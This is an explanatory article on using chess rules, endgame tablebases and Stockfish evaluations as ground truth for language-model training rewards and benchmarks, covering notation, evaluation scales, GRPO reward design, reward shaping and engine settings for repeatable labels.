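# Chess engines and puzzle answers as ground truth for training and testing AI models

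## What can be checked in chess, and how surely

In machine learning, ground truth means the answers against which researchers grade a model's output. For many questions people ask a language model (a program that writes text piece by piece, such as ChatGPT), those answers are expensive to collect or open to dispute. In chess they are cheap to collect, because a computer can check in a fraction of a second whether a move is legal, and can usually judge whether it is good, without a human grader. Researchers use these results both to train language models and to score them.

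The verdicts come from three sources, which are not equally reliable. The rules of chess determine which moves are legal and when the game is over. Tablebases, precomputed tables of small endgames, give exact results for positions with few pieces. For all other positions, researchers rely on engines such as Stockfish, which search possible continuations and return a best move and an evaluation, an estimate of who stands better and by how much. The rules and tablebases amount to proof, but an engine's evaluation can be wrong, even though no human could give a better one.

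### Writing down a position and a move

Researchers usually write a position in FEN, a one-line text code. Here is a position with four pieces, taken from Lichess' *lila-tablebase* (2018), the documentation of a tablebase server that the free chess site Lichess runs:

`4k3/6KP/8/8/8/8/7p/8 w - - 0 1`

The first field lists the board row by row, from the eighth rank to the first, with a slash between rows. Capitals stand for White's pieces, lowercase letters for Black's, and digits for the number of empty squares in a row. So `4k3` means four empty squares, the black king on e8, then three more empty squares. White has a king on g7 and a pawn on h7, and Black's pawn on h2 is one step from promotion. The `w` means White is to move. The first dash means neither side may castle, and the second means no en passant capture (a pawn capture allowed for one turn only) is available. The `0` is the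 number of half-moves since the last capture or pawn move, and the `1` is the move number.

Each side is about to make a queen, and it is White's turn. The best move pushes the pawn to h8, promotes it to a queen and gives check. In UCI notation this move is `h7h8q`, which gives the start square, the end square and a letter for the new piece. In SAN, the notation used in chess books, it is `h8=Q+`.

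SAN is easier for people to read, but its meaning depends on the position. "Nf3" gives only the square where a knight lands, so it is ambiguous if two knights can reach f3. SAN also marks checks with a plus sign and checkmates with a hash, which hints at which moves are strong. In *VAM*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to choose chess moves and required UCI to avoid these hints.

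### What the rules settle

A checking program starts by finding the move in the model's reply. Zhang and colleagues required their models to put it inside a pair of tags and counted anything malformed as invalid. The program then parses the text into a move, tests whether that move is legal, applies it and examines the new board. *Core*, part of the manual for the widely used Python library python-chess, distinguishes three ways to fail: text that is not a move, a move that is illegal in the position, and a move in standard algebraic notation (SAN) that could refer to more than one piece.

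White has nine legal moves in the example, four promotions on h8 and five king steps. The reply `g7f7` is valid UCI but illegal, because f7 is next to the black king. The UCI parser in python-chess also rejects `h7h8`, because it lacks the letter for the new piece, but another function in the same library fills in a queen by default. The grader's designer has to decide whether a model that omits the letter gets credit. The library's parsers also accept the "null move" `0000`, a pass, which chess does not allow. The function that applies a move to the board does not test legality, so a grader without a separate legality test will play an illegal move and continue from a nonsensical position.

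After `h7h8q`, Black is in check but still has legal king moves, so the position is not checkmate. Checkmate requires that the side to move be in check and have no legal move. If that side has no legal move but is not in check, the position is stalemate, which is a draw. A program decides these questions by going through a short, complete list of moves, so the answer doesn't depend on judgment.

Draws are harder to check. A player may claim one after fifty moves by each side without a capture or pawn move, and the game ends automatically at seventy-five, so a grader has to choose whether to treat a possible claim as a finished game. A player may also claim a draw when a position occurs for the third time, but a FEN doesn't record earlier positions, so a grader that receives only a FEN cannot apply this rule. The python-chess test for "insufficient material" considers which pieces remain but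 not where they stand, so it can miss positions in which neither side could ever win.

### What tablebases settle

Legality leaves open whether `h7h8q` is any good. With four pieces on the board, a tablebase answers that exactly.

The builders of an endgame tablebase work backwards from checkmate, without estimating anything. They list every arrangement of a given set of pieces and mark those where one side is already checkmated. Next they mark the positions from which a player can give mate at once, then those where every move by the defender leads to one of these, and so on, one half-move at a time. Any position still unmarked at the end is a draw. Captures and promotions lead to different sets of pieces, so the builders need the tables for those sets first.

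For the example, the Lichess server returns "win", lists `h7h8q` first, and gives checkmate in seventeen half-moves. Black's king moves to d7, the new queen takes the pawn on h2, and White's king and queen drive the black king to the edge of the board, where the queen mates it from a2 on White's ninth move.

A win/draw/loss (WDL) table holds only the result of each position. That is enough to grade a single move, but a player who used nothing else could shuffle pieces forever in a won position, since each shuffle keeps the win. Distance tables, which come in several kinds, fix this by measuring progress. Depth to mate, as *Road to Perfection* (2021) defines it, counts the half-moves to checkmate when the winner takes the shortest route and the loser the longest. Distance to zeroing (DTZ) counts only to the next capture, pawn move or mate that keeps the win. Captures and pawn moves reset the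 fifty-move count. In the example, depth to mate is 17, but DTZ is 1 because the winning move is itself a pawn move.

The choice of table can change a model's grade. Promoting to a rook on h8 also wins. The rook gives check, Black's king must move, and the rook then takes the pawn on h2. A WDL table gives the rook and the queen the same value, and so does a DTZ table, because White captures on the next turn either way. Only depth to mate separates them, because a rook takes longer than a queen to mate a bare king. An answer key that accepts only `h7h8q` would mark a provably winning move as wrong.

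Syzygy, the standard free set of tables, stores WDL and DTZ for every position of up to seven pieces, kings included, except those in which castling is still possible. python-chess' *Syzygy endgame tablebase probing* lists five WDL values: win, cursed win, draw, blessed loss and loss. In a "cursed win", one side can force mate, but the other can draw under the fifty-move rule. A "blessed loss" is the same situation from the defender's side. These values assume that a capture or pawn move has just occurred, so a tabulated win may be a draw if the counter in the FEN already stands at 80. DTZ values can also be off by one half-move because of rounding, which matters only very near the fifty-move limit.

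Complete endgame tables exist only for positions with up to seven pieces. Lichess' *Op1*, a post of February 2026, announced tables for eight-piece positions in which a white and a black pawn face each other on the same file. These tables take up 63 tebibytes and cover about 1.3% of legal eight-piece positions, but roughly half of the eight-piece endings that people reach. Full eight-piece tables are "not on the horizon". The post gives an example from the ninth game of the 1984 world championship match between Karpov and Kasparov. Analysts needed about thirty years to conclude convincingly that Black had only one drawing move, bishop to h1, and the new tables confirm it in one lookup.

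### What an engine estimates

A chess game starts with thirty-two pieces, and for most of the game an engine is the only practical way to judge a position. Eng search builds on minimax. The program lists the possible moves, the replies to each, and so on to a chosen depth, counted in half-moves. It gives the position at the end of each line a number, which is higher the better White stands. It then works back to the current position, keeping the highest number where White is to move and the lowest where Black is to move, because each player will choose the move that suits them best. The number that reaches the current position is the evaluation, and the line of play that led to it is the principal variation.

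In the four-piece example, a search three half-moves deep reaches the capture on h2, after which White has a queen against a bare king. Any reasonable scoring puts that position far in White's favour, but the search stops there, fourteen half-moves before the checkmate.

Engines search to depth one, then two, then three, a scheme called iterative deepening. A typical middlegame position offers twenty to forty moves, so a complete search soon becomes impractical. Stockfish's developers put the practical limit at depth eight, maybe ten, even at millions of positions per second. Engines therefore skip parts of the search. Once an engine finds a reply that refutes a move, it can safely ignore the other replies to that move. Other omissions are educated guesses. Pruning drops moves that look poor, reductions search doubtful moves less deeply, and extensions use the time saved to search lines that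 look important, such as checks, more deeply.

At depth 50, Stockfish 15.1 considers about 1.5 moves per half-move, or about 640 million positions in all. A search that tried thirty moves at every turn would reach that number in about six half-moves. A small neural network scores the positions at the ends of the lines, taking less than a microsecond for each, and its scores are also estimates.

The engine can therefore be wrong because the network misjudges the final position or because the search discarded the branch containing the refutation. The Stockfish developers say that their program misses some short mates until it searches to high depths, and that plain minimax would have found them sooner. But Stockfish is so much stronger than the best humans that the developers call rating it on the human scale "an almost impossible task". When a program this strong rates one move well above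 another, that is very strong evidence that the move is better. It isn't proof, because a program that is strong on average can still misjudge a particular position.

A second program can prove some engine claims from the rules of chess alone. If an engine reports mate in three, the program can usually confirm it by trying every defence to a depth of five half-moves. It cannot check an evaluation such as "White is slightly better" this way.

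### Turning a verdict into a reward

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is the main training method that uses such verdicts. A program checks the model's answer to a prompt and computes a numerical reward, and training makes highly rewarded answers more likely. The reward can be 1 for a correct move and 0 for anything else, or it can vary with the engine's evaluation.

GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, is a common way to do the training step. The model produces a group of *G* answers to the same prompt, and the method compares each answer with the others. If answer *i* earned reward *r_i*, its advantage is

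$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where *μ* is the mean of the group's *G* rewards and *σ* is their standard deviation. Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers that of the rest. Two brakes keep the change modest: a cap on how much credit a single update can earn by shifting an answer's probability, and a penalty for drifting away from a fixed reference model.

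Suppose a model answers the example position four times, with `h7h8q`, `g7h6` twice, and the illegal `g7f7`. If a move that keeps the win earns a reward of 1 and any other answer earns 0, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is about 0.43, so the promotion gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each of the others gets about −0.58. If all four answers were the same, every reward would equal the mean and the model would learn nothing from the group. Zhang and colleagues treat this as a central difficulty because models tend to repeat the move they already prefer.

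Because of the division, rewards of 0.52, 0.51, 0.51 and 0.51 produce exactly the same advantages as 1, 0, 0 and 0. The formula has no term for how certain a reward is, so a difference of one hundredth in an engine's estimate, which may be noise, affects training as much as the difference between keeping a proven win and giving it away.

### Why researchers choose chess

Chess is also practical to work with. Every position has a finite list of legal moves, so a researcher can have an engine grade all of them in advance; Zhang and colleagues used 100,000 positions with a value for each legal move. Human games are plentiful and can be filtered by the players' strength. For *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) drew a corpus of 54 billion tokens (the units of text that a model processes) from games that people played on Lichess in 2022, using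 a vocabulary of just 81 tokens. Models small enough to train many times can play passably, so researchers can vary one factor and see its effect.

Shen and colleagues also value chess because a grader can mark every move of a long solution as the model plays it. Tests of reasoning in ordinary language typically check only the final answer. A mathematics grader compares the model's last line with the key, so a wrong argument that reaches the right number earns full marks. Unit tests, which run a model's code on chosen inputs, check behaviour directly but only on those inputs.

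Their paper goes too far, though, in stating that strong engines can verify the quality of a move "exactly". Zhang and colleagues choose a safer word, "deterministically". With fixed settings, an engine gives the same position the same score each time, but that score can still be wrong. The rules of chess settle whether a move is legal, and a tablebase gives the correct result for every position it covers. A strong engine plays better than any human, but its score is still an estimate because it doesn't search every possible continuation.

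## Turning an engine's evaluation into a score for each move

An engine evaluates positions, but a reward has to score a move. The usual method is to play each legal move, evaluate the resulting position, restate the evaluation from the point of view of the player who moved, and map it to a number between 0 and 1. The reward is either that number or its distance from the best move's number. A mistake at any of these steps may go unnoticed for a whole training run, because the program can still run normally.

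### Evaluating every legal move

Engines print evaluations from the viewpoint of the side to move. After White opens with `e2e4`, Black is to move. A sample search of this position in Stockfish's *UCI & Commands*, the manual for the engine's text protocol, prints `score cp -41`, which means Black stands 41 centipawns worse. For White, who made the move, the score is +41. A grader that doesn't flip the sign will reward the model for its worst moves. The grader can instead search the position before the move and restrict the engine to `e2e4` with the `searchmoves` option. That score is already from White's viewpoint, so its sign should not be flipped. python-chess' *Source code for chess.engine* stores each score together with the side to move, so a program can request it for a named colour.

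When a move ends the game, the engine has nothing left to search, so the move's score comes from the rules of chess, with 1 for giving checkmate and 0.5 for stalemate. In python-chess, the `mate()` function returns 0 both for a player who is checkmated and for a player who has just given checkmate, so code that relies on it alone can score a win as a loss.

When an engine finds a forced mate, it prints a number of moves instead of centipawns, such as `mate 3`, with a minus sign if the side to move is losing. A parser that ignores the word `mate` could read this as three centipawns. The python-chess library ranks every forced mate for the mover above every centipawn score, with shorter mates higher, and does the reverse for mates against the mover. A program that needs a single number can supply a large constant, such as 100,000, which turns mate in five into 99,995. The resulting numbers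 rank the moves correctly, but the differences between them don't measure how much better one move is than another.

Tablebase wins are easier to miss because they look like ordinary evaluations. When its search reaches a position that the tablebase lists as won, Stockfish prints 20,000 centipawns minus the number of half-moves needed to reach that position, so 19,950 means it can be forced in fifty half-moves. A grader should check for values in this range before averaging, because one such score outweighs hundreds of ordinary ones.

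### Why raw centipawns make a poor reward

Lichess gives the main objection to scoring a move by the centipawns it loses. Losing 300 centipawns in an equal position is a major blunder, but losing 300 in a game that is already won or lost changes almost nothing. The python-chess documentation likewise warns against subtracting one score from another, because going from −100 to +100 matters far more than going from +300 to +500. Yet training depends on such subtractions, as in GRPO, which subtracts the group's mean from every reward.

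Forced mates make this worse. Suppose a model answers an equal position four times. Three of its moves lead to evaluations of 0, −50 and −300 centipawns, and the fourth allows a forced mate, which the grader records as −10,000. If these numbers are the rewards, the GRPO formula gives advantages of +0.60, +0.59, +0.53 and −1.73, so training would reinforce the 300-centipawn blunder almost as strongly as the best move. If the grader first converts the evaluations with the Lichess formula given below and counts the mate as 0, the advantages are +1.01, +0.78, −0.26 and −1.52, so training would discourage the blunder.

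Capping centipawns at, say, ±1,000 removes the outliers. It does nothing about the difference between losing 300 from equality and losing 300 from +900.

### How +100 came to mean an even chance of winning

A centipawn was originally a hundredth of a pawn, but in Stockfish the unit lost that meaning when a neural network took over the evaluation, because the network's output isn't tied to a count of material. The developer Joost VandeVondele tracked the effect in a November 2022 code change, reproduced in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20221105-0815* (2022), by listing the evaluation at which Stockfish had a 50% chance of winning against itself. It was 113 centipawns in June 2020, 115 in June 2021, 134 in April 2022 and 167 in July 2022. An evaluation of +134 therefore meant a 50% chance of winning in April 2022 but a smaller chance three months later.

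VandeVondele's change defined a Stockfish evaluation of +100 as a 50% chance of winning against itself at the long time control of Fishtest, the project's testing system. Each side gets 60 seconds plus 0.6 seconds per move. Most of the remaining games are draws.

Developers have to update the definition because the network keeps changing. They maintain a constant that sets how many of the engine's internal units make 100 centipawns. It rose from 328 to 345 in January 2024, after a change to the networks pushed evaluations up (Next Chess Move, *Dev Builds » 20240121-1145*, 2024), and from 377 to 385 in January 2026 (Next Chess Move, *Dev Builds » 20260115-2119*, 2026). An update on 1 September 2026, based on about two million games, cut it from 385 to 304, so an evaluation that the engine had printed as +78 became about +100 (Next Chess Move, *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504*, 2026).

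The September update changed the numbers Stockfish displays but not the moves it chooses. A move that lost 78 centipawns before the update lost about 100 after it. Anyone who stores centipawn labels should also record the exact engine version, because a rule such as "accept any move within 50 centipawns of the best" becomes stricter or looser from version to version.

### The model behind the win, draw and loss figures

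When the `UCI_ShowWDL` option is on, Stockfish prints three numbers that add up to 1,000. A line with `wdl 140 859 1` gives the side to move a 14% chance of winning, an 85.9% chance of drawing and a 0.1% chance of losing. The expected score is 0.140 + 0.859/2, or about 0.57.

The figures come from a formula that developers fit to self-play games. If *v* is the engine's internal evaluation, the probability of a win is

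$$W(v) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{(a-v)/b}}$$

The probability of a loss is *W*(−*v*), and the remaining probability is that of a draw. The parameter *a* is the evaluation at which the win probability reaches 50%, and *b* sets how gradually the probability rises around that point. Stockfish prints 100*v*/*a* as its centipawn score, so +100 always means a 50% chance of winning.

When VandeVondele introduced the figures in July 2020, *a* and *b* depended on the number of half-moves played, unlike in later versions. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20200701-0533* (2020) reproduces the code change. A contributor to the forum thread *Stockfish has included WDL stats in engine output* (2020) explained that the half-move count stood in for the phase of the game, which was harder to fit. An older version of Stockfish's *WDL model*, the guide to the fitting scripts, therefore ties +100 to a 50% chance of winning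 at move 32.

In Stockfish's 2025 source code, *a* and *b* depend on the material left on the board, and no longer on the move number. The count covers both sides, with one point for each pawn, three for each knight or bishop, five for each rook and nine for each queen. A full board has 78 points. The model treats any total below 17 as 17 and uses 58 as its reference point.

The documentation in *UCI & Commands* is out of date and still lists the half-move count as an input. The newest conversion in python-chess is for Stockfish 16.1, which used the move number. A researcher with a current engine should therefore read the WDL figures from the engine's output rather than recompute them with the library.

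The printed centipawn score depends partly on how much material is on the board. With the September 2026 parameters, an internal evaluation of 304 is printed as +107 on a full board, +100 at 58 points of material and +88 at 17 points or fewer. If a grader evaluates the position after each move, a capture and a quiet move with the same internal evaluation can get slightly different centipawn scores, because the capture lowers the material count.

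The WDL figures also contain less information than they seem to, because they are calculated only from the evaluation and the material count. A blocked position where neither side can make progress gets the same draw probability as a sharp one where a single mistake loses, if both are evaluated at 0.00 with equal material.

### Whose winning chances?

Lichess converts the same centipawns with a different formula:

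$$\text{Win\%} = 50 + 50\left(\frac{2}{1 + e^{-0.00368208\,\text{cp}}} - 1\right)$$

This is an S-shaped logistic curve, scaled to run from 0 to 100. Despite its name, Win% is closer to an expected score than to a probability of winning, because it has no separate term for draws and gives an equal position 50%. The curve comes from games between people rated about 2300 on Lichess. The blog post *This is how much ELO you are losing in the opening* reports a sample of 75,000 positions from rapid games.

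The table sets this curve beside the expected score from Stockfish's September 2026 model, at 58 points of material.

| Evaluation | Lichess | Stockfish |
|---|---|---|
| +50 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| +100 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| +200 | 0.68 | 0.997 |
| +300 | 0.75 | above 0.999 |
| +600 | 0.90 | above 0.999 |
| +900 | 0.965 | above 0.999 |

On the Lichess curve, a move that drops the evaluation from +300 to 0 centipawns loses 25 points, and one that drops it from +900 to +600 loses about 6. On Stockfish's curve, the first move loses half a game and the second loses practically nothing. The curves disagree most about moves between these cases. A drop from +600 to +300 loses a human player 15 points because people often fail to win from +300, whereas Stockfish almost never fails to win from there against an equal opponent.

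Both curves can be right because they describe different players, and grandmasters fall in between. In *Expected Score of Grandmasters based on Evaluation*, the Lichess blogger jk_182 analysed about 4,500 recent tournament games and kept those between closely matched players rated around 2500. The best-fitting logistic curve had a constant of 0.007545, about twice Lichess's, so +100 corresponds to an expected score of 68%. This curve overstated the grandmasters' results from about +300 upwards, and an arctangent curve, which flattens more slowly, fitted better.

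Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist who builds statistical models of chess players, found a much closer fit in the University at Buffalo's *CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Tuesday* (2025). He took more than 100,000 positions from games between players rated about 2000, grouped them by evaluation and plotted each group's average score. The points lie almost exactly on a logistic curve that levels off about 0.025 short of 0 and 1, because players sometimes escape from hopeless positions. Regan adds that positions from the same game share a result, so the sample contains fewer independent observations than positions. His earlier post *Depth of Satisficing* (2015) reports the same relationship, with a scale factor that varies by engine.

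Regan warns that the logistic curve is not a law about chess evaluations, because an engine's programmers can transform its evaluations in any way that keeps the moves in the same order, and the engine will play exactly as before. In *Sliding-Scale Problems* (2018), he argues that the elegant regularities in the data don't fix the underlying problems of scale. He also asks in the course notes, "whose win expectation will you use?", because the curve's slope depends on the players' rating.

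No curve is perfect for a language model in training, because the model plays like none of these populations. Stockfish's curve is the better choice if the aim is to keep the result that best play would give. However, it flattens in winning positions, so a model that cannot yet win with an extra rook gets almost no guidance on how to do it. The Lichess curve keeps a usable slope up to about +900, but it penalises some moves that a strong player could play without changing the result.

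Forced mates also need a score, whichever curve the designer chooses. For Stockfish's models, python-chess gives every forced mate an expected score of 1, so mate in one and mate in twenty score the same, and a model could postpone the mate indefinitely. For the Lichess curve, the library caps ordinary evaluations at ±1,000 centipawns, treats mate in one as 2,000, and lowers that by 100 for each further move, down to 1,100 for mate in ten or more. Mate in one then scores 99.9%, mate in ten 98.3%, and the best ordinary evaluation 97.5%. The engine reports a tablebase win as a centipawn score, which the library caps at 1,000, so a proven win rates below a mate in ten unless the grader handles it separately.

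### Value, loss and accuracy

Once the engine has evaluated every legal move, the reward for a move can be its value or its shortfall from the best move. Either can be measured in the engine's units or in the corresponding expected score, and Regan's post *London Calling* (2018) lists all four combinations.

The choice between value and loss makes no difference for GRPO. All answers in a group start from the same position, so the best move's value is a constant, and subtracting a constant from every reward leaves the advantages unchanged. The exception is a fixed penalty for illegal moves, which must be set below the range of scores for legal moves.

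Elsewhere, the choice between value and loss matters a great deal. In a lost position, even perfect play may earn an expected score of 0.02. The average value over many positions mostly reflects how good those positions were to begin with, while perfect play has zero loss in every position. Measures of playing strength, including ACPL, use losses for this reason.

Lichess turns losses into a percentage for each move:

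$$\text{Accuracy\%} = 103.1668\,e^{-0.04354\,d} - 3.1669$$

Here *d* is the drop in Win% from before the move to after it. No drop gives 100%, the fall from +900 to +600 gives about 75%, the fall from +300 to 0 gives 31%, and a drop of 80 points gives zero. The curve is steepest at the start, where each point of Win% lost lowers accuracy by about 4.5 points. This makes the score awkward as a reward, because small drops are the most likely to be noise in the engine's estimate. Comparing the evaluations before and after a move also adds some noise, because the later search starts one half-move further on and may reach something the earlier one missed. Giving every legal move the same search effort and comparing the results with each other avoids this bias.

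To score a whole game, Lichess averages two means of the move scores. One is a weighted mean that gives more weight to moves in stretches where Win% fluctuates, and the other is the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down strongly. Lichess says it tuned the calculation to match what players feel their accuracy should be, a goal that is sensible for a website but poorly suited to a benchmark.

### What four rewards pay for

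Zhang and colleagues defined three rewards from Stockfish's output. *Expected score* is the probability of a win plus half the probability of a draw. *Win probability* drops the second term. *Rank* ignores the size of the differences: with *n* legal moves, the move in place *k* earns

$$1 - \frac{k-1}{n-1}$$

so the best move gets 1 and the worst gets 0. (With one legal move the formula divides by zero, and the grader needs a special case.) A simple alternative is *clipped centipawn loss*, which subtracts the move's evaluation from the best move's, caps the difference at a limit such as 300, and divides by the limit to get a penalty between 0 and 1.

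The next table shows how much reward a model loses by playing the second-best of 31 legal moves in three positions. The expected scores and win probabilities use Stockfish's September 2026 curve, and the clipping limit is 300.

| Position | Best move | Second-best | Expected score | Win probability | Rank | Clipped loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn | 0 | −100 | 0.25 | 0.007 | 0.03 | 0.33 |
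| Won | +600 | +300 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| Lost | −300 | −600 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | 0.03 | 1.00 |

Expected score penalises the inferior move only in the drawn position, where it gives the opponent an even chance of winning. Clipped centipawn loss penalises it least there and gives the maximum penalty in the two positions that are already decided. Rank gives the same small penalty in every position. Rescaling the evaluations doesn't affect rank, which is an advantage, because it uses only their order. But rank spaces moves equally between 0 and 1 even when most of them are equally good, and it needs a separate rule for exact ties.

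Win probability gives a draw no more credit than a loss, so training on it can discourage moves that safely hold a draw. The table understates this fault. Suppose a model gives three answers in a drawn position, with evaluations of 0, −30 and −100. The move at −30 still draws about 97% of the time, while the move at −100 loses half the time. The expected scores are 0.500, 0.486 and 0.250. GRPO turns them into advantages of +0.77, +0.65 and −1.41, so training favours both safe moves. The win probabilities are 0.0066, 0.0015 and 0.00004. GRPO divides by their spread, which is also tiny, so the advantages are +1.38, −0.44 and −0.95, and training discourages the safe move at −30 as well as the move at −100.

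In the puzzle experiment by Zhang and colleagues, expected score also produced the strongest learning curve of the three rewards they compared.

### Adding up evaluation changes over a game

Each reward described so far is for a single move. A model that plays whole games could instead receive 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss. This needs no engine, because the rules of chess determine the result. But a game has dozens of moves and only one result, so the model gets little information about which moves mattered. Adding a reward each time the engine's evaluation improves could help, though doing this carelessly changes what the model learns to do.

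*Potential-based shaping* is the safe way to do it. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 that extra rewards of the following form leave the best policy unchanged:

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The potential Φ can be any function of the position, such as the expected score from the model's side. The positions *s* and *s′* come from two consecutive turns of the model, with the opponent's reply in between. The discount γ is the one the training method applies to later rewards. The potential of a finished game must be zero.

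With γ = 1, suppose the expected score at the model's successive turns is 0.50, 0.55, 0.45 and 0.70, and then the game ends. The extra rewards are +0.05, −0.10, +0.25 and, for the last step down to zero, −0.70, which add up to −0.50. Every intermediate evaluation is added once and subtracted once, so the total is always minus the first evaluation, whatever happens in the game. A win is therefore still worth one point more than a loss from the same starting position.

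The argument holds even if the evaluations are wrong. A bad potential can slow learning or keep a limited training run from reaching its goal, but it cannot make a losing strategy the best one. The objective is still the result of the game, which the rules decide.

Small departures from the formula break this guarantee. If the designer leaves out the last step, the extra rewards in the example add up to +0.20, which the model keeps even if it loses. If the designer rewards improvements but doesn't penalize setbacks, the model can gain extra reward by repeatedly giving up its advantage and regaining it.

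Shaping also has no effect when a training method gives each game one total reward and compares games from the same starting position, as GRPO can. The shaping rewards add the same constant to every game's total, and subtracting the group mean removes it. They help only if the method assigns credit to individual moves.

The guarantee doesn't extend to training on isolated positions, where the model makes one move and the exercise ends once the engine has evaluated it. No later moves cancel the engine's evaluation and no game result overrides it, so if the engine scores a wrong move highest, the reward trains the model to play that move.

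## Setting up the engine and testing how far to trust it

An engine's settings affect how often it ranks a wrong move first. They also determine whether anyone else can reproduce the labels, which are the stored scores and best moves that later serve as rewards or answer keys. Stockfish's defaults and published advice suit detailed analysis of a single position, but labelling a million positions calls for some different choices.

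### The version and the stopping rule

A Stockfish release sets the rules of the search, and a separate file, named by the `EvalFile` option, contains the neural network that scores positions. The default file name identifies the network because it includes the first twelve digits of a hash of the file's contents. Some releases, including 16.1, load a second network through `EvalFileSmall`. The build may also affect evaluations. In *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines*, Martin, Khelladi and colleagues (2025) repeated another team's analysis with the same release, Stockfish 15. Some evaluations differed slightly, and they suspect the cause was a different build for a different platform.

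Every search also needs a stopping rule, which can be a depth, a number of nodes (positions visited) or a time.

Depth is a poor measure of how much an engine searches because each release prunes differently. From the starting position, Stockfish 10 visits 4.19 million nodes to reach depth 20, Stockfish 15.1 visits 558,000 and Stockfish 17 visits 631,000, according to Stockfish's *Useful data*. At depth 49, version 10 needs about 338 times as many nodes as version 17. The newer versions are stronger despite visiting fewer nodes, so "depth 20" means little without a version number.

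With a time limit, the amount of search depends on the processor and on whatever else it is running. The depth reached also varies from position to position. The Lichess blog post *Exploring the python-chess module* gave Stockfish 16 two seconds for each position of a short game, and the engine reached depths between 23 and 27, apart from the mate at the end. The post warns that a second run may give different results.

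A node limit is the best choice for labels. Stockfish is deterministic on a single thread, so from the same starting state it visits the same nodes in the same order. A limit of 100,000 nodes stops it at the same point on a slow machine and a fast one. The limit is approximate, and a sample request for 1,000 nodes in the manual stops at 1,003, but the overshoot is repeatable. A search that stops partway through a depth can end on a line marked `upperbound`, where the number is only the highest the score could be. A parser should skip that line and keep the last exact score.

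### Threads and memory

When Stockfish runs on several threads, they search the same position in parallel and share results through common memory. Which thread stores a result first depends on the operating system's timing, so the search differs slightly from run to run. A contributor to the Lichess forum thread *Puzzles* points out that results can then differ even with the same version and a fixed depth.

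Using extra threads also wastes a little computing time when there are many positions to label. In one of Stockfish's tests, eight threads gained 179 Elo points over one thread, while giving one thread eight times as long gained 218. (Elo is the standard rating scale, on which a 100-point lead means an expected score of about 0.64.) Running eight single-threaded engines on different positions avoids this loss and keeps the labels repeatable.

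The shared memory is the hash table, where the engine stores results for positions it has already searched. If the table is too small, new results overwrite useful old ones. Cutting it from 64 MB to 1 MB weakened Stockfish 15.1 by about 48 points at a minute per game plus 0.6 seconds per move, while cutting it to 16 MB made no measurable difference. The developers advise keeping the table less than 30% full. Short searches stay well below that limit. In one of the manual's examples, about 51,000 nodes fill only 2% of the default 16 MB. The table's size affects which results survive, so it belongs in the record even when it doesn't affect strength.

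If the grader doesn't clear this memory, a label depends on which positions the engine searched earlier. The command `ucinewgame` clears the hash table and everything else the engine stored during the previous search. The grader should then send `isready` and wait for the reply, because clearing takes time. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) describes training data made without this step. Stockfish 16 spent 50 milliseconds on each legal move and kept its memory from one move to the next, so the moves it evaluated first got less accurate labels.

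*Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (2024) reports a related effect in Leela Chess Zero, an engine that uses a larger neural network than Stockfish's to choose which lines to explore. One copy of the engine played and another evaluated, both with the same settings. The evaluating copy was stronger in practice because it analysed each position several times and reused its stored results.

### Scoring one move or all of them

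An engine normally works out an exact value only for its first choice. It only has to show that the other moves are no better, which takes much less search. Raising `MultiPV` to 5 makes it find exact values for five moves, which leaves less time for the best one when the search has a time limit. Under a time limit, Stockfish 15.1 lost 97 Elo points with `MultiPV` at 2 and 235 with it at 5. At a fixed depth of 18, it instead gained 46 and 64 points, presumably because the extra search no longer took time from the first choice.

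If a grader needs only the best move, `MultiPV` should stay at 1. To score every legal move, the grader can raise `MultiPV` to the number of legal moves or run a separate search for each move. Giving each separate search the same node limit treats all moves equally, but it uses as many nodes on hopeless moves as on good ones.

Stockfish uses no tablebases by default, but it can read them during a search if `SyzygyPath` is set to their location. Six-piece tables added about 16 Elo points to Stockfish 10 but only 2.7 to Stockfish 15. They can still change individual labels a great deal, because Stockfish scores tablebase wins very highly. The record should therefore state which tables the engine had. For positions with seven pieces or fewer, a direct lookup makes the search unnecessary.

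Two other options, `Skill Level` and `UCI_LimitStrength`, are designed to weaken the engine's play, so both should stay at their defaults. *LLM CHESS* (2025) is a good example of how to report engine settings. It lists Stockfish 17, depth 20, no time limit, one thread, 128 MB of hash, `MultiPV` at 1 and skill level 20.

The following commands request a repeatable score for the move `g1f3` after both sides have advanced their king's pawns two squares:

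```
setoption name Threads value 1
setoption name Hash value 16
setoption name MultiPV value 1
ucinewgame
isready
position startpos moves e2e4 e7e5
go nodes 100000 searchmoves g1f3
```

### What a million positions cost

Suppose each position has 30 legal moves and each move gets its own search of 100,000 nodes. A million positions then require 30 million searches, or three trillion nodes. Stockfish's developers measured about 1.29 million nodes per second for a 2023 version on a Ryzen 9 3950X, a 16-core desktop processor. If one core sustains that speed, the job takes 647 core-hours, or about 40 hours on all 16 cores. At an assumed price of four cents per core-hour, it costs about $26.

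| Labels for a million positions | Core-hours |
|---|---|
| Best move only, one search of 1 million nodes | 216 |
| All 30 moves, 100,000 nodes each | 647 |
| The same, then the top three moves again at 1 million nodes each | 1,294 |
| All 30 moves, 1 million nodes each | 6,472 |

These figures are somewhat low, because processors slow down when every core is busy and clearing the memory 30 million times adds to the total. The third option seems to make the best use of computation for rewards, since it spends the extra computation on the contenders for best move.

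### Missed mates and false wins

Pruning can make Stockfish overlook a short mate. Martin and colleagues measured how often this happens by comparing each position with its mirror image, an equivalent position with the colours swapped. At depth 20, Stockfish found the mate in only one position of the pair for more than 3% of randomly generated positions and 0.4% of positions from Lichess games. The true rates of missed mates could be higher, because the comparison cannot detect a mate that Stockfish misses in both positions. A grader that must rule out a short mate can run a separate search that tries every move and every defence for a few half-moves.

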